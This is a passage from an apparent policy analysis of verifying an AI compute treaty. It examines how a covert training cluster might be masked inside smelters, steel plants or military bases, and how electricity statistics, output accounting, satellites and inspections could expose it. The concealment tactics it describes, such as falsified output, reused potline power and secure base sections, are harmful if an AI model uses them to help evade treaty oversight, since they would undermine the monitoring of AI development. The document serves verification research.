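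The American total is the EIA's forecast for 2026, as reported in *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027 as Data* (EconoTimes, 2026). The agency expects generation to rise 2.7% over the year, or about 115 TWh, which is some 130 times the hall's use. It attributes the growth in electricity use to data centers and expanding manufacturing, according to *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* (Walton, 2026). A covert hall would therefore add to the kinds of demand that are already rising for innocent reasons.

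Kentucky and Qinghai, which both have aluminum smelters, use little enough electricity that an extra 100 MW would change their totals by about 1%. But a cold winter or one factory's closure can change them by more. State and provincial totals therefore can't single out a covert cluster, though they might support a suspicion based on other evidence.

US electricity statistics are unusually detailed. EIA (2025) collects its electricity data through ten surveys, some annual, some monthly and one daily. The daily survey gives hourly demand for several dozen grid areas, usually within a day. Monthly sales figures by state and customer type are published after about two months. They are based partly on a sample of utilities, so the agency revises them when fuller annual data arrive. Annual figures for individual utilities are published about ten months after the year ends.

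The utility figures offer the best chance of seeing the hall in public data. They list sales to industry separately, and for a small utility with one smelter, those sales nearly equal the site's electricity use. At the 800 MW smelter, a hall running all year would raise them by an eighth. But the verifier could not tell from the figure what the extra electricity was for, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s could have finished a run of 10^27 FLOP long before the figure was published.

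China's National Energy Administration publishes monthly totals of electricity use by agriculture, industry, services and households within about three weeks, faster than the American sales figures. The China Electricity Council, an industry body, adds figures for provinces and for energy-intensive industries such as metals. No regular public series gives each local utility's sales by customer type, so a foreign verifier can't isolate a single smelter's electricity use as it sometimes can in the United States.

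In 2015 the Chinese government also raised its published estimates of past coal use by up to 17% for some years. Electricity figures are probably more reliable because they come largely from meters. But two state-owned companies run most of the grid and hold the customer records. Moving 0.876 TWh from one category to another would mean altering a provincial total by 1% or less, and outside analysts probably would not notice.

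### What will the new reporting rules add?

Even the total electricity use of American data centers is an estimate. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put it at 176 TWh for 2023, excluding cryptocurrency mining, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). *Information Is Power*, a paper by Maksimov for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains how researchers make such estimates. One method is to multiply the number of installed servers by their typical power use and add an allowance for cooling. Another is to start from regional electricity totals and estimate the data centers' share.

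The estimates are much too loose for a comparison of server sales with data center electricity to reveal hidden use, although chips whose power is billed as smelting would appear only in the sales. The same laboratory expects data centers to use between 6.7% and 12% of American electricity in 2028. At today's level of generation, that range spans over 200 TWh a year, more than 250 times the hall's use.

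From 2027, measured figures may replace some of the estimates. In April 2026, the EIA told two senators that it planned a mandatory survey of data centers, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Its November notice proposing an annual survey does not specify whether operators would have to reply, according to Voltgrid News. Public comments close on January 26, 2027. The survey would cover separate computing areas inside larger buildings as well as whole data centers, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That definition could include a hall of chips inside a smelter, but the EIA would have to know about the hall to send its owner a form.

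Even an honest answer would be of limited use to a treaty inspector. The EIA would collect the data under a 2018 confidentiality law that lets it use individual answers only for statistics, so it couldn't share them for enforcement without the company's consent. The law helps the agency get truthful answers, but it could also prevent the government's own investigators from seeing a site's figures that the government already holds.

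The European Union has a similar arrangement. Since 2024, it has required data centers with at least 0.5 MW of IT capacity to report their energy use. The annual deadline has been May 15 since 2025. The EU publishes totals and keeps the individual reports confidential. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

Utilities will provide a second American source. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which became law on December 3, 2026, covers both AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). 商傳媒 reports that the law requires the EIA to add computing sites to the annual form on which utilities report their sales. Before the House vote, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cited a Senate fact sheet that described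 a separate figure for electricity sold to data centers.

Separating these sales would remove declared data centers from the other categories, making it easier for analysts to compare the remaining industrial sales with industrial output. A covert data hall would still be counted under industry as long as the utility believed its customer was making aluminum.

The same law could also create more look-alikes. It makes computing customers pay for the grid upgrades they need, so some companies will have a commercial reason to avoid being labeled as data centers. An amendment now before the House would exempt data centers that mainly provide communications services. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an analysis by the environmental law group Earthjustice that the exemption might extend to cloud and AI services. The amendment concerns costs, not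 statistics, but if customers start to argue over what counts as a data center, a verifier will find more mislabeled loads that have nothing to do with an AI agreement. Utilities, however, will have a stronger reason to check whether customers are labeled correctly.

Federal regulators have set higher thresholds for grid reliability. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a requirement that utilities put customers of 50 MW or more on a register of large loads, which 商傳媒 links to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid, has proposed standards for computing loads of at least 50 MW on lines of 100 kilovolts or more. A smelter would already be on the register as a smelter. The NERC standards would apply to the 100 MW hall only if someone had identified it as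 a computing load. A 10 MW cluster would fall below both thresholds.

### What US officials still cannot see

Officials know little about the electricity use even of data centers that aren't hiding it. Maksimov writes that an operator applying for a grid connection reports the data center's peak demand, which reveals little about how the load will behave. Many companies publish only a company-wide electricity total, so Amazon's total could combine data centers with warehouses and grocery stores. Of the thirteen large AI data center operators examined in a 2024 study that Maksimov cites, only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported data centers separately from the rest of the company.

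Grid operators also lack measurements. Most large loads have no real-time monitoring equipment on site, so after a sudden drop in demand, investigators have to use recordings from nearby points on the grid. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued an alert at its highest level. Its first recommendation was to collect detailed information about computing loads, but NERC's reliability standards did not apply to the owners of those loads at the time, so they had no duty to provide it.

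The US government could require more data without a new treaty. According to a letter to the EIA published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, a 1974 law lets the government require data from any facility engaged in "major energy consumption", which would include smelters and steel plants. The EIA already surveys manufacturers' energy use every four years, and EIA (2026) proposed making the survey annual. A yearly electricity figure from each smelter would be most useful to a verifier alongside the smelter's output in tonnes.

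## Can a factory's output show that its electricity went elsewhere?

Aluminum production gives a verifier a second way to estimate a smelter's electricity use, because each tonne of metal takes a roughly known amount of power to make. Specific energy consumption is the electricity a plant uses per tonne of product. A verifier can multiply it by the plant's output and compare the result with the meter reading:

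Unexplained electricity = metered electricity − (output × specific energy consumption)

Suppose a smelter makes 500,000 tonnes of aluminum a year at 14 MWh per tonne. It should use 7 million MWh, an average load of about 800 MW. A 50 MW cluster running all year would use another 438,000 MWh. If the verifier attributed all the site's electricity to aluminum, the smelter would seem to use 14.9 MWh per tonne, about 6% more than it actually does. A 100 MW cluster would raise the apparent figure by about 12.5%, to 15.75 MWh per tonne.

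### Other smelters or the plant's own past?

A figure of 15.75 MWh per tonne would not stand out among the world's smelters, since it falls within the range of 13 to 16 MWh that Seo gives for smelting in general. *Different technology packages for aluminium smelters worldwide* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) inventories 249 smelters that make 98% of the world's primary aluminum, and plots their energy use on a scale from 12 to 17 MWh per tonne. Much of the difference between smelters comes from technology, since newer pots that run at higher currents tend to need less electricity per tonne.

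Published averages can also mislead a verifier who overlooks what they include. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* has two measures. One counts the alternating current (AC) a smelter takes in for its pots and supporting equipment, such as pollution controls. The other counts only the direct current (DC) that reaches the pots. Both leave out electricity used by the casting and carbon anode plants, which a meter at the site boundary may include.

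Fastmarkets' *LME WEEK 2016* (2016) gives the institute's averages for 2015 as 13.4 MWh per tonne for the world and 12.9 MWh for China. Figures that low probably measure DC electricity. A smelter with no hidden cluster that takes in 14 MWh of AC per tonne would appear to use 4 or 5% too much electricity compared with the world average. That difference is most of what a 50 MW cluster would add.

The plant's own past is a much better standard, because the physics of the pots limits how far its consumption can move. For the DC part,

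MWh per tonne = 2.98 × V / η

where V is the voltage across one pot and η is the current efficiency, the share of the current that ends up producing metal. At 4.2 volts and 94% efficiency, a pot uses 13.3 MWh per tonne. An operator who blamed the pots for a 50 MW cluster's electricity would have to claim that the average voltage had risen to almost 4.5 volts, or that efficiency had dropped to about 88%. Smelters record both closely. Extra voltage also turns into heat, and that much of it could damage the pots' lining.

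A smelter's electricity use per tonne also changes for legitimate reasons. Aging pots use more power, and a potline coming back into service uses electricity for weeks before it makes much metal. Modernization can hide a cluster if, for example, new pots cut the smelter's needs by 6% in the year a 50 MW cluster starts up, because apparent use then stays at about 14 MWh per tonne. The verifier would need new measurements after any refit of this kind.

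A plant's history is harder to get than an average. Companies report figures to the International Aluminium Institute voluntarily, and it publishes only regional totals to keep individual companies' data confidential. For China it relies on estimates or sources outside the industry. Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data fairly readily because it is less sensitive than most intelligence, but a plant's monthly output may be a commercial secret. Many smelters also generate their own power, so there may be no utility reading to compare with the output.

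### A steel plant masks less

An electric-arc steel plant that makes 1 million tonnes a year at about 0.45 MWh per tonne has an average load of 51 MW. Adding a 100 MW cluster would triple the plant's electricity use.

| Extra load | Smelter, MWh per tonne | Increase | Arc-furnace plant, MWh per tonne | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | – | 0.45 | – |
| 10 MW | 14.2 | 1.3% | 0.54 | 19% |
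| 50 MW | 14.9 | 6% | 0.89 | 97% |
| 100 MW | 15.75 | 12.5% | 1.33 | 195% |

Steelmaking's electricity use per tonne varies more in percentage terms, because it depends on the quality of the scrap, how much gas the burners use and whether the furnace also melts iron made from ore. A change of 5 or 10% from one year to the next could have an innocent cause. But 10% is only 5 MW at this plant, compared with 80 MW at the smelter. Even a 10 MW cluster would raise the steel plant's figure by 20%, more than a different mix of scrap could easily explain.

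### How large a gap is large enough?

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem of deciding when a gap in the accounts means something. Under the IAEA's material balance accounting, a plant operator declares how much uranium or plutonium it had at the start of a period, how much came in, how much went out and how much is left. As Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes, inspectors check these accounts regularly with measurements of their own. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* has a term for the difference, material unaccounted for (MUF):

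MUF = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

MUF is rarely exactly zero, even at an honest plant, because every term contains measurement error. Inspectors therefore compare it with its expected standard deviation, σ. To limit false alarms to 5% of honest cases, they set the alarm at about 1.65σ. A diversion must be about 1.65σ above that threshold, or 3.3σ in total, to trigger the alarm 95% of the time.

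At a big plant, 3.3σ can be a lot of material. A factory that extracts plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year handles roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium. If measurement errors amount to 1%, σ is 80 kg and the smallest diversion that an annual balance would reliably reveal is about 260 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb, so the accounts alone are too coarse and inspectors have to add seals and cameras.

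The same arithmetic works for a factory's electricity. Suppose the smelter's specific energy consumption normally varies by 1% a year, which is 8 MW, and its output figure is accurate to 0.5%, or 4 MW. The revenue meter adds less than 2 MW of uncertainty. Combined, these give a σ of about 9 MW. If the verifier can compare the smelter only with other smelters, the uncertainty in specific consumption might be 5%, or 40 MW. For the steel plant, the table uses an assumed 5% variation around the plant's own past average.

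| Comparison | σ | Smallest load reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| Smelter with other smelters | 40 MW | 130 MW |
| Smelter with its own past | 9 MW | 30 MW |
| Arc-furnace plant with its own past | 2.6 MW | 9 MW |

The verifier would catch a 50 or 100 MW cluster at the smelter if it had the plant's history, but could easily miss either one without it. Even with the history, 30 MW might go unnoticed, which is enough to run and cool about 15,000 H100s. At full speed, those chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day, but would take about two years to reach 10^27. Output accounting is therefore much more useful for enforcing proposals with higher limits.

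If a verifier applied the 5% rule once a year to all 249 smelters in the inventory by Tan and colleagues, about 12 honest ones would exceed the threshold, few enough for inspectors to visit.

Meters on the potlines would make the test more sensitive. If the potlines draw 750 of the smelter's 800 MW, everything else, from fans to casting furnaces, draws 50 MW. A cluster of 10 or 15 MW would be hard to miss in that remainder. Software that separates the loads behind a single meter would be less intrusive, but it has worked only on a much smaller scale. *Nonintrusive Load Monitoring for Machines used in Manufacturing* (Gebbe, 2019) tested it on a milling machine and a plastic-molding machine, and estimated the energy use of most components with at least 85% accuracy. Part of the method looks for the jump in power when a component switches on or off. Potlines and training clusters both run for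 months without switching off, so they would produce few such jumps.

An inspector who finds plutonium missing does not have to prove where it went before reporting the gap. An AI verifier could likewise treat an unexplained 50 MW as grounds for a visit without first showing that chips used it.

Accounting can miss undeclared sites, however. According to Baker, the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Attention then shifted toward secret plants, but Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, argued that accounting at declared plants was still the foundation of the system because so much plutonium flowed through them. A smelter with a hidden data hall is a known factory with a secret use, so it falls between the two cases. Accounting can reveal it only if the agreement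 requires smelters to submit accounts, even though smelters normally contain nothing that an AI treaty restricts.

### What happened when economists tried this on China

Economists have long compared China's reported output with its energy use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) cites the use of energy monitoring to check economic data as a precedent for finding unauthorized data centers. The precedent is mixed. In 2001 Thomas Rawski, an economist at the University of Pittsburgh, pointed out that China's official economic output had grown by about 25% between 1997 and 2000 while its reported energy use had fallen by about 13%. He concluded that the growth figures were badly exaggerated.

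Other researchers thought the energy figures were at fault. The government had ordered thousands of small coal mines to close, but many kept operating, and the statistics no longer counted their coal. Officials later revised the figures for coal use upward. Electricity use kept rising throughout the period.

Electricity use became a popular way to check China's economic figures after a leaked American diplomatic cable quoted Li Keqiang, a provincial party chief who later became premier. Li had told the US ambassador in 2007 that he judged his province's economy by its electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because the output figures were unreliable. In 2015, China's electricity use rose by 0.5% while the government reported economic growth of 6.9%, and skeptics doubted the growth figure. Its defenders replied that steel and cement were shrinking while services, which need far less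 power for each yuan of output, were growing.

John Fernald, Israel Malkin and Mark Spiegel of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had compared China's official growth figures for an earlier slowdown, in 2012, with indicators that included electricity and other countries' records of trade with China. They found the growth figures broadly consistent with those indicators. But the electricity figures may have been manipulated too. In June 2012 The New York Times reported, citing power industry executives, that local officials had pressed plant managers to hide the full extent of the slump in demand.

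The argument was hard to settle because the electricity a national economy uses per unit of output changes with its mix of industries. The same comparison is far more precise for a smelter, which makes one product by one process. But it is just as vulnerable to a false output figure, and the operator of a covert cluster would have a strong motive to supply one.

### Can the operator invent the missing metal?

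To explain the electricity of a 100 MW cluster, the smelter would have to overstate its aluminum production by about 62,600 tonnes a year. Actually making that much metal should leave traces outside the electricity system. Each tonne of aluminum takes about 1.93 tonnes of alumina, so the plant would have to account for some 121,000 extra tonnes of alumina, or two to three large shiploads. It would also have to account for about 25,000 extra tonnes of carbon, because smelting consumes the carbon anodes. At 25 tonnes per truck, the finished metal would fill 2,500 trucks a year, or seven a day.

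The steel plant would have to overstate its output by far more. At 0.45 MWh per tonne, 100 MW over a year is enough to make almost 2 million tonnes of steel, twice the plant's actual output. The plant would have to claim that the same furnace was melting three times as much scrap as before.

Records of alumina deliveries are most useful when someone outside the suspect state keeps them. If the alumina comes by sea, the exporting country has customs records, and commercial services track the ships. If it comes by rail from a refinery in the same country, as it does for most Chinese smelters, a dishonest government could alter the records at both the refinery and the smelter. It would still have to make the false figures agree with the refinery's bauxite and fuel inputs and with the records of the metal's supposed buyers.

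Deliveries differ from production because plants keep stocks. Two weeks' output at this smelter is about 19,000 tonnes, or 4% of the annual total, so an uncounted change in the stockpile could offset much of the discrepancy. Inspectors would have to count the stocks in the yard and silos at the start and end of the year, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium.

### Estimating output from heat and emissions

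Satellites can observe some production without the operator's help. TransitionZero, a research group in London, developed a satellite method for steel because companies do not consistently publish the output of individual plants. *Combining Multi-Satellite Products for Monitoring the Steel Industry* (2026) tests a similar approach. The researchers counted how often spots inside two Spanish steel plants looked abnormally hot in 1,246 satellite observations from 2016 to 2024. They built models from these counts and official production data through 2023, added French and German plants, and estimated each country's steel output for 2024.

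For Spain, the estimates ranged from 8.8% too low to 5.7% too high, depending on which of three heat indices the researchers used. For France they were up to 14.6% too high, and for Germany all three were 12 to 15% too low. The official figures were national totals, which the researchers divided between the two Spanish plants by capacity, so the accuracy for a single plant is unknown. The researchers concluded that each site needs its own model.

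An estimate with a 15% error would be too imprecise to expose a 100 MW cluster at the smelter. The error corresponds to 75,000 tonnes of aluminum, or 120 MW of electricity, which is more than the false output needed to hide the cluster. Aluminum output would probably also be harder to measure than steel output. The study looked at blast-furnace plants, where iron reaches about 1,600°C and some of the hot material is in the open. A smelter's pots run at about 960°C, under covers and inside long buildings.

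Satellites are better at showing whether a production line is running at all. SatVu, a British company that sells thermal satellite images, reports in *From Heat to Carbon* that weaker heat from two of the blast furnaces at Dunkirk in France indicated they were idle. In May 2026, SatVu released the first images from its second satellite. These images are meant to show whether an industrial site is working normally, Tarre (2026) reports in *SatVu reveals refinery activity in first HotSat-2 images*.

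Mistakes happen even with this simpler question. Another British company, Earth-i, tracks copper and nickel smelters by their hot spots. In *Savant introduces new methods to detect Copper and Nickel smelter activity*, the company acknowledges that the heat data are inconsistent for about 10% of smelters, which can make a working plant look idle. It has added other methods to check those sites.

Emissions offer a further check, but published estimates may not be independent of what the operator reports. Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates greenhouse gas emissions from individual facilities worldwide, uses satellite images and machine learning to estimate activity at steel plants. *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2025) reports that the coalition has compared none of the emissions it attributes to manufacturing with on-site measurements.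 It has compared 58% of them with other datasets and has not evaluated the accuracy of the remaining 42%. For power plants, it has checked 85% of emissions against on-site data.

Climate TRACE also derives some plant-level figures by dividing national totals among facilities according to their size or known production. When recent data are missing, it repeats the figure for the same month of the previous year, so a potline that had stopped could appear to be still running. A verifier should find out how Climate TRACE produced a plant's figure before treating it as evidence about the plant.

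Direct measurements of perfluorocarbons would be more convincing. A smelter produces these gases during anode effects, disturbances that occur when too little alumina is dissolved in a pot, and they have few other industrial sources. Finding newly emitted perfluorocarbons downwind would be good evidence that a smelter was running. But the amount depends on how often anode effects occur, so a well-run smelter emits little even at full output.

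Carbon dioxide from the anodes follows production more closely, at about 1.5 tonnes per tonne of metal. But if the smelter has its own coal-fired power plant, that plant emits roughly eight times as much, and it would be difficult to separate the two sources by satellite.

### When a potline stops but the electricity doesn't

Idle potlines are common, and a cluster could take over their power without any increase at the meter. The Environmental Integrity Project (2023), an American advocacy group, reported that the six smelters then left in the United States were running at about 60% of their combined capacity and had made about 860,000 tonnes of aluminium in 2022. Running the unused 40% would have taken roughly 900 MW.

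Suppose one of the 800 MW smelter's four equal potlines stops and a cluster takes over its 200 MW. The plant now makes 375,000 tonnes a year, but the site still uses 7 TWh. If the plant reports its output honestly, its apparent consumption rises to 18.7 MWh per tonne, above the top of the scale that Tan and colleagues used. A cluster that took only half of the freed power would raise the figure to about 16.4 MWh, still 17% above the plant's past level. The output check is therefore very effective at detecting this substitution.

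The operator could try to explain the gap with the plant's power contract. Long-term contracts often oblige a smelter to pay for a fixed amount of electricity whether or not it uses it, so payments may continue after a line stops. But the smelter's meter measures only the electricity the site uses. If the owner resells the surplus, the meter reading falls and the buyer has a record of the purchase. If the reading stays the same, something on the site is still using the electricity.

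Alternatively, the operator could pretend that the fourth line never stopped. It would then have to falsely report making 125,000 tonnes of metal a year and using about 240,000 tonnes of alumina. Satellite heat readings would be most useful in this case, because the verifier would only need to detect that one line in four had gone cold, not measure output to within a few percent. The chips would also give off heat, but at a far lower temperature than molten salt.

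Inspectors visiting the site could quickly tell whether each potline was running by reading its current and checking whether the salt in its pots was molten or solid. If a line had stopped but the site was still drawing its 200 MW, they could trace the cables to whatever was using the power.

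## Are military bases and national laboratories better hosts?

An inspector who can enter a smelter can check whether its potlines are running, but may never be allowed into a military base. Secrecy laws restrict who can visit, photograph or describe such sites, and a government can withhold their records from its own citizens as well as from foreigners. Nuclear weapons laboratories have similar protection. These rules would help the owner of a covert cluster, especially a government. But most bases use far too little electricity to mask a large cluster, and foreign intelligence services probably watch bases more closely than aluminum plants.

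### How much power do they use?

The Department of Defense's *FY 2023 Sustainability Scorecard* puts the department's electricity use at 28.9 million MWh for the year, an average of 3,300 MW, or about as much as four large smelters. The department has more than 500 installations, so the average installation draws less than 7 MW.

Larger bases use more electricity. A US Army Corps of Engineers planning manual gives the example of an air base with 9,000 people that averages about 4 MW and peaks at 11.7 MW. At the same rates per person, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, with roughly 50,000 soldiers, would average 23 MW and peak at 65 MW. A few bases can draw far more. The largest wind tunnels at Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee have motors that can draw well over 100 MW, but they run only during tests, so a steady load would show up between tests, as it would between batches at a steel plant.

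National laboratories have larger steady loads because they run supercomputers. In benchmark tests, Frontier at Oak Ridge drew about 25 MW, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore about 30 MW, and Aurora at Argonne about 39 MW. Livermore raised the power supply of its main computing complex from 45 to 85 MW for El Capitan, so it could power more machines without a new connection.

Intelligence agencies do not publish their electricity use, but the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA) at Fort Meade, Maryland, drew 65 to 75 MW in 2007, according to press reports. The agency's Utah Data Center, on a National Guard base south of Salt Lake City, reportedly has a capacity of 65 MW.

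| Host site | Load | Increase from 10 MW | From 100 MW | From 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air base with 9,000 people | 4 MW | 240% | 2,400% | 24,000% |
| Army base with 50,000 people | 23 MW | 43% | 430% | 4,300% |
| El Capitan supercomputer | 30 MW | 33% | 330% | 3,300% |
| Utah Data Center | 65 MW | 15% | 150% | 1,500% |
| 800 MW smelter | 800 MW | 1.3% | 12.5% | 125% |
| Fort Bliss data center, as planned for 2029 | 3,000 MW | 0.3% | 3% | 33% |

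A 10 MW cluster might pass for new equipment at the Utah center or at a large laboratory. A 100 MW cluster would more than double the load of any site in the first four rows, so anyone with the utility's records would notice it.

In the United States, more than 150 civilian electric cooperatives serve military and Coast Guard sites in 41 states, and they own and run the grids inside 33 bases, according to NRECA's *NEXT Conference Co-ops Share Insights on Serving Military Bases*. A base is sometimes a cooperative's largest customer.

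Other utilities, such as water suppliers, also keep records that can reveal what a site does. In 2014 The Salt Lake Tribune asked the city of Bluffdale how much water the NSA's Utah Data Center used. The NSA objected that anyone with the figures could work out the center's computing power, but a state committee ordered the city to release them. A foreign verifier can't count on a similar ruling in a country without public-records laws.

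A base's managers may not know how much power each building uses. MVRPC (2025), a regional planning commission in Ohio, posted a briefing about a military installation that had only 154 of the 225 electricity meters it needed. Manufacturers no longer supported three quarters of its electric meters. Inspectors would have to install meters before they could compare supply with use building by building, as they might on a data-center campus.

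At a weapons laboratory, a government might be able to break the agreement without adding any electrical load. The El Capitan supercomputer has 44,544 chips, each about as fast as an H100 at AI arithmetic. At full speed, it could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, in under seven hours, or one of 10^27 FLOP in about nine months. It is officially used for classified nuclear weapons research. If the government used it to train an AI system instead, the laboratory's monthly electricity use could stay the same.

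### Companies are moving onto government land

Since 2025 the US government has offered companies land for data centers that would use far more power than most bases or laboratories do now. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025) notes that the Department of Energy, which owns the national laboratories, had offered 16 sites. In July 2025 the department chose four to develop first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Savannah River, and Paducah in Kentucky, where the government used to enrich uranium. That October, Nvidia announced a system for Argonne with 100,000 Blackwell chips. It would draw several times as much power as the laboratory's Aurora supercomputer.

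The Army's largest project is at Fort Bliss in El Paso, Texas. In March 2026 the Army conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle to build a data center there, and the data-center company CyrusOne to build one at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where the Army tests defenses against chemical and biological weapons. The companies will pay for construction and operation, and the Army will receive computing capacity in return for the land. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that the sites cover 1,384 and 1,201 acres, respectively, and will cost about $2 billion each. *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* projects initial operation at Fort Bliss in fiscal year 2027 and at Dugway in 2029.

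Army officials said in April 2026 that Fort Bliss would start with about 100 MW of computing and need 3,000 MW by 2029 (Texas Tribune, 2026). The local utility, El Paso Electric, has about 2,900 MW of generating capacity for all its customers. The 3,000 MW figure may be optimistic, because $2 billion would pay for roughly 250 MW at the cost per megawatt that TeraWulf expects for buildings and infrastructure at Hawesville.

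The Army had no final agreement with Carlyle in April. In May, Escobar (2026), who represents El Paso in Congress, wrote to the Army secretary about the project's scope, infrastructure demands and security. In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* now reports, relying on another journalist's account, that Carlyle has leased the land. The magazine says the military has identified at least a dozen installations as possible sites over the past two years, but counts only two deals.

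More military bases may host data centers. Cook (2026) reports in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* that the Army is offering 25-year leases at nine bases, with proposals due by January 18, 2027. The Army wants power plants, preferably with data centers beside them, and will reject proposals for data centers alone. The Air Force has invited proposals for bases in several states, including California, Georgia, Arizona and Tennessee, and later added three sites in Alaska. Wallstreetcn reports that most of the newer sites were still at the bidding or assessment stage, without contracts.

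### Why the next addition would be harder to notice

An unexplained 100 MW would be the largest load at an ordinary base, but 3% of the total beside a declared 3,000 MW campus. A 10 MW cluster would be about the size of the campus's metering error. Earlier readings would be less useful for detecting a hidden cluster than at a smelter, because the campus's load would be growing by hundreds of megawatts a year.

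The campus would also provide an innocent explanation for chip deliveries, cooling towers and electrical contractors, which would look odd at an infantry base. According to the Texas Tribune, Carlyle would use most of the Fort Bliss data center for its own business, while the military would have a more secure section. A covert cluster would most obviously go in that section. Carlyle would know how much power its own halls used, and its lenders and customers might ask about it, but none of them would necessarily know what the Army was running in the secure section.

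There may also be fewer public records than for a private project. The expansion at the former Massena smelter appeared in a town planning application and in the grid operator's queue. El Paso Electric said in April that the Army had not formally asked it for service, and officials had not decided whether the data center would connect to the grid. If a private company builds a separate gas plant for it, the site may never appear in a grid operator's queue. The Army does plan an environmental review before construction, which would put some information on the public record.

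Military rules will make power plants more common on bases whether or not they host AI clusters. The Belfer Center's *The Hidden Security Challenge* (2026) explains that by the end of 2030 every installation must have power for its critical missions available 99.9% of the time, and that the law promotes using several different energy sources. Cook reports that, under new Pentagon rules, most American bases must be able to operate for at least three months without outside supplies. The nine proposed sites would need backup power within an hour of a grid failure, for at least 14 days. A new generator or fuel store on a base will therefore be weak evidence of anything unusual.

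Leases for data centers on federal land can last up to 50 years, and the government may keep ownership and inspection rights, according to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026). Inspection rights could help American officials check on a private tenant, but they wouldn't help a foreign verifier who suspects the American government itself.

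The best time to prepare for verification is before the first data halls open. A verifier could record a base's existing load and collect plans for each building during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. The verifier would find it much harder to establish what was there before once several hundred megawatts of commercial computing are running.

### Does a base attract more attention than it avoids?

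Building on a secret site can attract the attention that a covert cluster's owner wants to avoid. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) used satellite images to describe a network of new military sites near the silos. *China's Area 51 Is Undergoing A Massive Expansion* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) followed construction at a remote airbase at Lop Nur and suggested what kind of aircraft might be coming, based on the size of its new hangars. Intelligence agencies have better satellites than journalists do and presumably see more.

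These examples can't show how often such observers miss something, since nobody reports sites they didn't notice. A launch pad or a large hangar is also easier to recognize from above than a hall of chips inside an existing building.

The energy analyst Joseph Webster has argued that one Chinese base, nicknamed Beijing Military City, might already be cover for an AI campus. Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center* describes the base as a 1,500-acre command center under construction about 20 miles southwest of the capital. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, an article about American strategy, Webster (2025) wrote only that China "may be considering" a huge AI campus there.

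In the newsletter post *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster argues that a command center would explain the guards and the underground construction. The site also has plenty of room, at about 16 times the area of a campus that Meta planned in Louisiana. A nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. Training also works best when all the chips are close together, which favors one very large site.

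Webster adds that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, and that his review was only preliminary and non-specialist. He also says a covert program would try to conceal any evidence. That is true, but it means that finding none hardly counts against his theory, and one could suspect any closed base in China on the same grounds.

The site is big enough, since it is slightly larger than Carlyle's plot at Fort Bliss. But land is easy to find, and Webster doesn't estimate the site's power supply. Beijing uses roughly 140 TWh of electricity a year, an average of 16,000 MW. A 1,000 MW campus would add about 6% to that and would need either several high-voltage circuits or a large power plant with its own fuel supply. Evidence of either would be a much better reason for suspicion than the site's size. A 100 MW cluster would be much harder to rule out from outside, because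 it would add only 0.6% to the city's use and could be part of a genuine command center.

### How inspectors enter secret sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for challenge inspections of sites that hold unrelated secrets. After inspectors reach the host country's point of entry, the host has up to 36 hours to take them to the site's perimeter and up to 108 hours to let them inside. While the inspectors wait at the perimeter, they can monitor the exits and check vehicles that leave.

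Inside, the host can use a procedure called managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment and limit chemical tests to showing whether banned substances are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings instead of seeing them all. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way.

The convention also lets the host cover its computers or log them off. An AI agreement would need to change this rule, since inspectors would be looking for the computers. The host could still cover screens, labels and network connections, as long as the inspectors could see the racks, power cables and cooling pipes. The inspectors could measure average power over an hour or more, because second-by-second readings might reveal something about the running program.

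Inspectors could choose which buildings to enter much more effectively if they had electrical records. Suppose a base has 40 buildings large enough to hold a cluster, and the inspectors are allowed to enter ten. If one building contains a cluster and they choose at random, they have a 25% chance of finding it. If they first inspect the substations and find that only eight of the buildings have a supply of more than 1 MW, they can visit all eight. They would still miss a cluster of a few dozen chips, which could run on the supply of an ordinary office building.

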